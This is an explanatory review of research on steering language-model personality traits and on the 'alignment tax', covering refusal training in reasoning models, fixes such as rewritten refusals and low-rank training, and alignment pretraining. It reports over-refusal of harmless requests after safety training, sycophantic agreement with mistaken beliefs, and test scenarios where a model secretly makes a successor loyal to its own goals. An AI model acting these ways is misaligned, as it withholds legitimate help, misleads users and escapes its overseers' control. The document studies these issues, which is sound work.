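Managers sometimes want one difficult person on a team to challenge bad ideas. Keluskar and colleagues tried this by making only one member disagreeable. GPT-4o research teams whose first member was disagreeable reached 9.7 milestones, compared with 3.5 for wholly disagreeable teams and 10.5 for ordinary ones. For all three models tested, teams with a disagreeable first member did no better than ordinary teams of the same model in either task.

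### The claim that 14 of 19 effects match people

Chen and colleagues make the broadest claim that models resemble people in this respect. They compared how their Big Five settings affected scores on standard tests with what psychology predicts, and report that 14 of 19 effects went in the predicted direction.

If each comparison were an independent coin toss, the chance of 14 or more matches would be

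(11,628 + 3,876 + 969 + 171 + 19 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁹ = 16,664 ÷ 524,288 = 3.2%

where the numbers in parentheses count the ways to get exactly 14, 15, 16, 17, 18 and 19 matches. That would be fairly good evidence, but the comparisons are not independent. If suppressing openness disrupts a model's reasoning, its scores will probably fall on several tests at once, and each fall counts as another match.

At the other extreme, suppose all the tests for a trait move together. Chen and colleagues' fixed predictions were that high openness, conscientiousness and extraversion would help and high neuroticism would hurt. All four averages went the predicted way, which would happen by chance one time in 16, or about 6%.

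Even four matches may be too many to count, because each prediction is that the more desirable end of the trait will do better. As with agreeableness, pushing an assistant model toward the less desirable end may disrupt it more, and that alone could produce all four matches without any resemblance to human psychology.

For agreeableness, Chen and colleagues predicted only that the effects would be "task-dependent". Almost any set of results would fit that prediction, since scores on different tests rarely change by exactly the same amount. A useful prediction would specify which tasks agreeable models should do better on and which they should do worse on.

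The count is also doubtful. The researchers report that high openness beat low openness on 7 of 8 benchmarks, but they used only six. They may have counted models instead, since they tested eight. They give match rates of 87.5% for openness, 87.5% for conscientiousness and 57.1% for neuroticism. The smallest counts that produce these rates are 7 of 8, 7 of 8 and 4 of 7, so these three traits alone would need at least 23 comparisons, more than the total of 19.

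The human findings behind the predictions depend on what researchers measure. *Low Correlations between Intelligence and Big Five Personality Traits* reports a correlation of −0.02 between conscientiousness and a number-series test, a common measure of reasoning. *Non-Cognitive Predictors* reports a correlation of about 0.20 between conscientiousness and academic achievement. If a benchmark of difficult puzzles is more like an intelligence test than a year of schoolwork, the human findings imply almost no benefit from conscientiousness, so higher scores for conscientious models would not match them.

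The relative importance of the traits also differs between people and models, which counting only the directions of the effects would miss. *The Relationship Between Intelligence and Personality Traits Differentiated by Gender* notes that openness and neuroticism have the strongest links with intelligence in people. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* gives correlations of 0.25 to 0.33 for openness and −0.10 to −0.15 for neuroticism. In the models, openness also had the largest effect, but the effect of extraversion was nearly as large, and neuroticism had the smallest effect of the five traits.

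In a stricter test, researchers would write down a prediction for each trait and task before running the models. Some predictions should contradict the simple rule that the desirable end of a trait does better, because only those can distinguish a human-like pattern from general disruption. The researchers would also need to impose each trait to a similar degree, include random pushes that disrupt the model equally, and treat several tests of one model as related evidence. Above all, they would have to show that a trait's effect differs between tasks by more than chance would explain.

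The social skills results are a rough test of this idea. Judge and Zapata found that extraversion was less valuable, and agreeableness more valuable, in human jobs that require attention to detail. Steering the model toward extraversion lowered its score for detail management from 50.0% to 41.2%, as the human result would suggest. But steering it toward agreeableness lowered the same score to 36.5%, the opposite of the human result. These results come from one model and about 50 questions, so they can't settle whether the job-dependence carries over to models, though predictions like these can be tested.

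### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A steering study compares a model with itself, so the researcher knows that the intervention caused the change, whereas a validity coefficient can't establish causation. But validity coefficients describe ordinary differences among employees, and researchers often steer models far outside that range. Few companies employ people who are very unkind, selfish, cold and harsh, so studies of workers provide almost no evidence about how such people would affect a team.

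The size of an effect in people also can't be compared with its size in models. A human correlation of 0.10 means that performance rises by a tenth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of the trait, but nobody knows how many human standard deviations correspond to a steering strength of 1, or to an increase from 70.5% to 78.5% in agreeable choices. Researchers can still compare the direction of an effect in people and models, and perhaps how several effects rank by size.

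Supervisors rate an employee's performance over months, including whether the employee keeps promises and gets along with colleagues, while benchmarks mostly count correct answers. Agreeableness could improve the kind of work supervisors rate without increasing the number of correct answers, in people as well as in models. The SocialEval questions are somewhat closer to work that involves other people, but recognizing a line of dialogue that shows leadership is still very different from leading people.

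A model's apparent traits can change with a sentence in the prompt. In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini a personality questionnaire with and without a prompt about a recent divorce. With the prompt, it scored 10.3 points lower on extraversion and 11.6 points higher on neuroticism, on scales with a maximum of 60. A model whose personality shifts this much with the topic of conversation may not show the same traits in every job.

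**Words and conduct.** Models can also talk in line with a trait and act against it. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B toward altruism and forgiveness while it played simple games about money. Steering toward altruism worked much as expected. When the model could give another player any part of $100, it gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it.

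Steering a model toward forgiveness did not make it act more forgivingly in a game where the other player had previously betrayed its trust. The steered model wrote about second chances and rebuilding confidence, and a judge model rated it as more forgiving. But it sent less money than the unsteered model, often around $30, as a cautious first step. A study that measured forgiveness only from the model's words would have mislabeled its behavior.

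A language model learns from text about people, including novels, management advice and psychology papers. If writers often portray gentle people as poor leaders, a model steered toward gentleness may do badly on questions about leadership because it is imitating that portrayal. Its results would then match what people believe about agreeableness, whether or not that belief is true.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at cases where people's beliefs differ from the evidence. For example, the experts overrated agreeableness in healthcare, and people commonly overrate optimism. If models match the beliefs rather than the evidence in such cases, imitation is the better explanation.

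Steering a model with a trait vector can damage its basic ability to answer questions. When Zhang and colleagues added an ordinary trait vector for neuroticism to their model, only 14% of its answers on the personality test were usable. In one, it wrote more than 20 times that it felt stuck and didn't know what to do. Steering it the other way left only 28% usable. The method caused this damage, since the autoencoder feature for the same trait left at least 94% of the answers usable. Both vector results are far worse than psychologists would expect from ordinary differences in neuroticism, so they are weak evidence about how anxious or calm workers perform.

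### Naming the job

These differences leave little reason to apply coefficients from human studies to models. The more modest claim that a trait's effect on performance depends on the task still holds. The best evidence is from bargaining, where changing agreeableness consistently changed how often models reached a deal, while the same change had mixed effects on coding. The claim doesn't require models to have personalities like ours, since different tasks reward different behavior no matter who does them.

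The same change to a model can be worth making for one job and not for another. Suppose a company makes its model more agreeable and considers using it as both a support agent and a code reviewer. The support agent succeeds if it finds the right fix and the customer stays long enough to apply it. The reviewer succeeds if it spots a serious fault and keeps objecting when the programmer insists that the code is fine. In each job, the overall success rate is the product of the success rates of the two steps.

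| Invented figures | Ordinary model | More agreeable model |
|---|---|---|
| Support: finds the right fix | 90% | 88% |
| Support: customer applies it | 70% | 80% |
| **Support: problem solved** | **63.0%** | **70.4%** |
| Review: spots the fault | 80% | 78% |
| Review: keeps objecting | 90% | 70% |
| **Review: fault stopped** | **72.0%** | **54.6%** |

The agreeable model loses 2 points of technical ability in both jobs. Customer support improves anyway, because more customers complete the fix. Code review gets much worse, mostly because the model gives in. Even if a better method of imposing the trait restored the lost ability, the model would still stop only 56.0% of faults in code review.

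Even "support" covers more than one task. Helping a customer with a password takes patience, but when a customer demands a refund that the rules don't allow, the model has to refuse politely, and one that gives in too easily would fail much as it does in code review. "Agreeable" may also be too broad. A reviewer that words its objections kindly but doesn't withdraw them could keep the 90% in the table, so the company should test one before deciding that code review needs a disagreeable model.

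## What the evidence means for alignment-tax arguments

The phrase "alignment tax" dates back to at least August 2019, when the AI researcher Paul Christiano used it in a talk, according to Wiktionary's entry on *alignment tax*. He described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk. Yudkowsky was concerned with time. In a 2017 essay listed in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *alignment tax*, he argues that aligning an advanced AI makes it take significantly longer to develop.

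Christiano sees two ways to deal with the tax. Developers can accept it, for example by agreeing with their rivals that all of them will, or researchers can look for methods that reduce it. LessWrong's entry, also called *alignment tax*, describes a range from no tax, where an aligned system is as good as an unaligned one, to the maximum tax, where developers either deploy an unaligned system or get no benefit from AI at all. According to the entry, the actual tax is probably somewhere in between.

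*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits the first study of the tax to Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. Her team reported in 2021 that modest interventions, such as a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not reduce the performance of large models. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on people's judgments of its answers to make InstructGPT, which scored lower than GPT-3 on some tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original training text into the fine-tuning removed most of the drop.

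Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, describes that episode in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. His three taxes are:

| Tax | What the developer gives up | Leike's example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Ability, compared with an unaligned model | InstructGPT's lower scores |
| Development | Staff time, computing and payments to raters | Roughly 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost |
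| Time to deployment | Months between the raw model and a releasable one | About nine months for GPT-3, later about three |

AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes nearly the same division, into performance, cost and date. Experiments on traits measure only the performance tax.

Leike also suggests converting that tax into money by estimating how much extra computing the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If it must write two answers to every question and keep the better one, its running cost doubles, so the tax is 100%. If it must write four answers to a tenth of the questions, the extra cost is 3 × 10% = 30%. (Leike gives 40%, which includes the answer the model would have written anyway.) Some losses are hard to recover this way; for example, a sycophantic model could write four answers that all agree with the user.

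### The safety tax in reasoning models

Most recent measurements concern reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train a model to reason first and then train it to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of refusal training on s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it five times over on a set of 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. Some refusals followed a short, fixed passage of reasoning, and others a long one.

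| Version of the model | Reasoning, average of three tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals lowered the model's scores by more than its reasoning training had raised them. The 7-point loss from reasoned refusals is less certain, because one of the three tests has only 30 questions and the loss is about 1.6 standard errors if the scores are independent.

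The loss of capability also varied between models. Training on reasoned refusals lowered a DeepSeek model's score on the GPQA science questions by 1 point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. The same training lowered the score of a model called LIMO by 8 points without reducing its harmful answers, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Xie and colleagues trained a smaller version of s1.1, with 7 billion weights, on three different sets of refusals. With each set, its average on three safety tests rose to between 98% and 100%, but its reasoning average fell from 57.8% to 18.5%, 40.7% or 21.1%, depending on the set. (On another safety test, the rate of harmful answers ranged from 1% to 40% across the sets.) Such different losses in reasoning at similar rates of refusal suggest that something in the training examples other than refusal caused much of the damage.

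Part of the loss may also come from the model learning to write out less reasoning, as with the DeepSeek model trained on chat replies, because the short refusals contain almost no working. Xie and colleagues also cut responses off at 5,000 tokens, which can lower the score of a model that reasons at length. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 57.4% before its reasoning training to 28.7% afterward. The training is unlikely to have erased half of the model's knowledge, so the cutoff may explain some of the drop.

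### Cheaper ways to teach refusal

Xie and colleagues suspected that training a model on text unlike its own caused the damage. They therefore had the model rewrite each refusal, and the reasoning before it, in its own words, and trained it on the result.

| Set of refusals | Reasoning after training on the originals | Reasoning after training on the rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
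| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |

Safety stayed about the same, except for a 3-point drop with DirectRefusal. In another test, the number of examples stayed at 600 while the share of rewritten ones rose from none to all. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, which is good evidence that the wording of the refusals matters.

Another approach is to change less of the model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that full fine-tuning on refusals altered most layers in roughly 40 to 100 separate directions, although earlier work suggests that refusal depends on only a few. Low-rank adaptation at rank 1, the lowest possible, made three models with 7 to 14 billion weights about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to its original level. They tested plain harmful requests but not jailbreaks.

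Their theory explains when this should work. In a simplified mathematical model,

damage to the old skill ∝ (rank used − rank needed) ÷ dimensions of the old skill

Here, a skill's "dimensions" are roughly the number of independent directions it depends on. Reasoning depends on many, so it should tolerate an oversized update well. Following simple instructions should tolerate it less well, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman did find that low-rank training stopped helping with ordinary instruction-following models. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that it does help with such models, so the method's limits remain unsettled.

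When Xie and colleagues combined low-rank training with rewritten refusals, the average safety score rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and reasoning rose from 57.8% to 59.2%. With the original refusals, safety stayed at exactly 38.3%, so the training apparently had almost no effect. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman made their models safe with low-rank training on a version of the same refusals, so the training settings probably matter a good deal.

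Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train for safety and reasoning together and correct each step where the two conflict. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights improves a score fastest. Write g_s for the safety gradient and g_r for the reasoning gradient. If their product g_s · g_r is negative, a step toward safety makes reasoning worse, and the method replaces g_s with

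g_s′ = g_s − (g_s · g_r ÷ ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

Suppose g_s = (−2, 3) and g_r = (1, 0). Their dot product is −2, and the corrected step is (0, 3). The correction removes the −2 component, which would harm reasoning, and keeps the 3, which doesn't affect it. The guarantee that reasoning isn't harmed holds only for small steps, because the formula ignores how the gradients change during the step.

| Size of model, in weights | Capability before | Capability after |
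|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| 671 billion (MMLU only) | 86.6% | 85.3% |

Average capability changed very little, while safety improved substantially. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44% to 93%. But averaging the capability scores obscures a drop on one coding test from 39.8% to 33.7%, or about 10 questions out of 166.

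Safety training has a larger drawback that capability tests don't measure. It can make a model refuse harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. In Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, such refusals rose from 4.7% to 22.3% after training, and to 47.7% when the training left out harmless examples. Xie and colleagues' model answered every harmless request of this kind before training, but only half after training on the original short refusals.

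### Alignment before fine-tuning

Developers can also start instilling good character earlier, during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. They then gave the models scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own goals. The model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time without the added documents and 9% of the time with them.

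The difference lasted through later fine-tuning. With a prompt asking the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well, so a developer wouldn't have to retrain from scratch.

The average capability score fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when the researchers added the documents. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax. But in the version with documents throughout training, scores on a school science test and a test of everyday physical reasoning each fell by 11 points. In the two versions that added the documents later, MMLU scores fell by 6 points. Each pretraining run used about 20,000 hours of high-end chip time, so the team could not repeat the runs to see how much scores vary by chance.

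### The argument in steps

The worry behind the alignment tax is that the market will punish developers who take alignment seriously. As an argument about traits, it goes:

1. Aligning a model means giving it certain traits.
2. Those traits lower its capability.
3. The loss falls on abilities that buyers or rivals care about.
4. Better methods and larger models do not remove the loss.
5. Competition therefore favors less aligned models.

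### Does alignment require these traits?

A capability loss from making a model warmer or more optimistic is an alignment tax only if alignment requires warmth or optimism. A blunt model that tells the truth and accepts correction may be doing exactly what its developers and users intend. Warmth can also accompany dishonesty, as it does in a con artist, and an optimistic model that overstates the chance of success gives its user worse information to plan with.

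The extra factual errors in the warmth experiment also fit poorly with the idea of an alignment tax because some of them are alignment failures. Few people who ask a medical question want the model to confirm a mistaken belief, so a model that does so has become less aligned as well as less accurate. Warmth and honesty are both desirable, but those models became warmer and less honest. Counting all their lost accuracy as an alignment tax would misclassify some misalignment as a loss of capability.

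Refusing harmful requests is closer to what people usually mean by alignment, but it is only a small part of it. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on most of these safety tests. Tice and colleagues' scenarios about deception and self-preservation are closer still, but in them the model only has to choose the better of two written options, which is very different from behaving well in a real, unmonitored job.

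### Do the traits cause the loss?

Much of the capability loss from steering seems to come from the intervention itself rather than the trait, and the refusal results suggest the same about fine-tuning. With one set of refusals, Xie and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model lost 39 points on reasoning under ordinary fine-tuning, 9 points when they rewrote the refusals, and none when they also used low-rank training. Refusing harmful requests therefore doesn't necessarily make a model worse at mathematics.

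The smallest capability loss observed at a given level of a trait is an upper limit on the loss that the trait itself causes, provided that the training method doesn't also add capability. Sun and colleagues' method may add some, because it includes training on mathematics and code. Without that training, their models might have lost a little more capability.

There is some evidence of a deeper conflict between reasoning and safety. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compares a reasoning direction in activation space, which separates correct from incorrect reasoning, with a safety direction, which separates refusal from compliance. From the middle layers on, the two directions were slightly but consistently opposed in two models, with an average cosine of about −0.13. Moving the activations 10 units toward correct reasoning would therefore move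 them about 1.3 units away from safety. A method that moves activations only at right angles to the reasoning direction might avoid this conflict, but it would move them slightly less toward safety.

Surveys disagree about how to read such results. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) treat some loss as inevitable and note that the fixes still leave a slight disadvantage. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against assuming that safety must reduce usefulness. The newer results on refusal and mathematics favor Ulurmak and Kurban. Nobody has done comparable experiments on honesty or caution in general with as many methods.

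### One trait, several tax rates

Buyers plainly care about the abilities that refusal training damaged, such as mathematics, science and coding. With traits like agreeableness, the answer depends on the buyer's mix of work. The overall effect is a weighted average:

change in performance = sum of (share of work × change on that kind of work)

In the invented example of the support agent and the code reviewer, more agreeableness raised success by 7.4 points in support and lowered it by 17.4 in review. Two companies with different mixes of work would see opposite results:

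| Mix of work (invented) | Ordinary model | More agreeable model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% support, 10% review | 63.9% | 68.8% | +4.9 |
| 30% support, 70% review | 69.3% | 59.3% | −10.0 |

The two models tie when support makes up about 70% of the work (17.4 ÷ (7.4 + 17.4)). No single figure describes how much agreeableness reduces capability, and a developer who sells to both companies could avoid most of the loss by offering two versions.

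The shares should also be weighted by the value of each success. If stopping a fault is worth ten times as much as solving a customer's problem, the first company is worse off after the change, even though review is only a tenth of its work.

A benchmark average also reflects a mix of tasks, usually weighted equally by default. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model that saw the added documents throughout training lost about 4 points on average, but it lost nothing on instruction following and 11 points on physical common sense. The loss to a buyer would therefore depend on which of these abilities they needed.

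### Will better methods and larger models remove the loss?

Better methods have already removed most of the reasoning loss from refusal training. It is harder to say what size does. Xie and colleagues trained both the 7-billion and the 32-billion version of s1.1 on the same short refusals, but used somewhat different tests. On the three tests they gave to both, the losses were:

| Training | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
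|---|---|---|
| Original refusals | 46.6 points | 26.3 points |
| Rewritten refusals | 9.2 points | 8.8 points |

The larger model lost much less capability than the smaller one under crude training. With better data, the difference nearly disappeared, and both models still lost about 9 points. Being larger may mainly reduce the harm from bad methods, as the mixed results on steering also suggest, but a comparison of two sizes of one model isn't enough evidence to be sure.

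Caution probably makes a model less helpful in a way that no training method can entirely prevent. A model often can't tell whether a question about poisons comes from a novelist or a poisoner. If it refuses whenever the chance of harm seems to exceed some threshold, lowering the threshold stops more poisoners but also turns away more novelists. Only better judgment about who is asking can reduce both harmful answers and needless refusals at once. This part of the alignment tax should therefore shrink as models become more capable, but it won't reach zero while some harmful and harmless requests look identical.

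Honesty can also lower a model's score without making it less capable. Suppose a model knows 60 of the answers on a 100-question test with four options per question. It scores about 70 if it guesses the rest, but 60 if it admits that it doesn't know them. A test that deducted points for wrong answers could give the honest model the higher score. People who rely on the answers may well prefer the honest model, but a customer who compares published scores will see an alignment tax of 10 points.

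### How much tax a competitor can afford

Leike argues that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for companies that sell access to language models, because customers can easily switch to a competitor. He cites OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. People adopted those rivals more widely, though he notes that the products also differed in other ways.

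Timing also discourages companies from accepting an alignment tax. As *pop culture alignment research and taxes* observes, companies often wish afterward that they had taken more care, but beforehand the risk of losing to a faster rival is easier to see. If each generation of models loses some capability to alignment and then helps build the next, the losses can also compound.

Benchmarks may miss losses that matter to buyers. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks could no longer separate the leading models well. They also cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. A finding of "no significant loss" on tests like these is therefore little reassurance to a company whose customers do harder work than the tests cover.

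Still, a capability loss alone doesn't mean that competition favors less aligned models, because buyers pay for more than capability. A bank may accept a slightly weaker model that doesn't leak its customers' data. Competition can also discourage honesty because of what users like to hear, which the argument leaves out. Some users enjoyed the flattering version of GPT-4o, so a more honest rival could lose customers even if it were just as capable.

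The tax matters less where nobody is competing for customers. Leike's example is using AI for alignment research. If the research for each new model would normally cost 1% of that model's development budget, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%. A developer could afford this if the results arrive in time to be useful.

### Whether alignment can pay for itself

If alignment makes a model more useful, the tax is negative. Leike thinks this is already true for most uses of language models. A raw model is hard to use because it only continues text, whether or not that helps the user. In OpenAI's comparisons, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a gain that outweighs any plausible loss on a translation test.

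The comparison makes alignment look better than it should, though. No company today would sell a raw model as an assistant, so the relevant comparison is with a model trained just as hard to be helpful but much less hard to be honest or safe. Helpfulness is the part of alignment that the market rewards anyway. Leike himself adds that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests.

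Evidence that safety training in the narrower sense raises capability is limited. In *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026), adding a training objective that rewards safety in both the reasoning and the final answer was associated with higher scores on all four reasoning tests. But the baseline was the same safety method without that objective, so the result shows that one kind of safety training can be better than another. It provides little evidence about whether an aligned model outperforms an unaligned one. The gains of 1.5 and 0.5 points in two of Sun and colleagues' models are small enough that they could be due to chance.

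A stronger argument for a negative alignment tax is that customers spend less time checking a model they can trust. A customer who can't rely on a model has to check everything it does. If an aligned model needs checking only one time in ten, it can be the better choice even if it is slightly less capable. None of the experiments on traits or refusals measured this benefit, because benchmarks grade answers against a key and don't count the time a customer would spend checking them.

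Critics reply that training cannot remove every tradeoff. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, made this claim in a 2021 post titled "Safety-capabilities tradeoff dials are inevitable in AGI" (AGI is AI with general, human-like ability). One such tradeoff is between speed and human approval of an agent's actions. Approving every action slows the work, however well the model was trained, and a company in a hurry can always speed it up by approving fewer.
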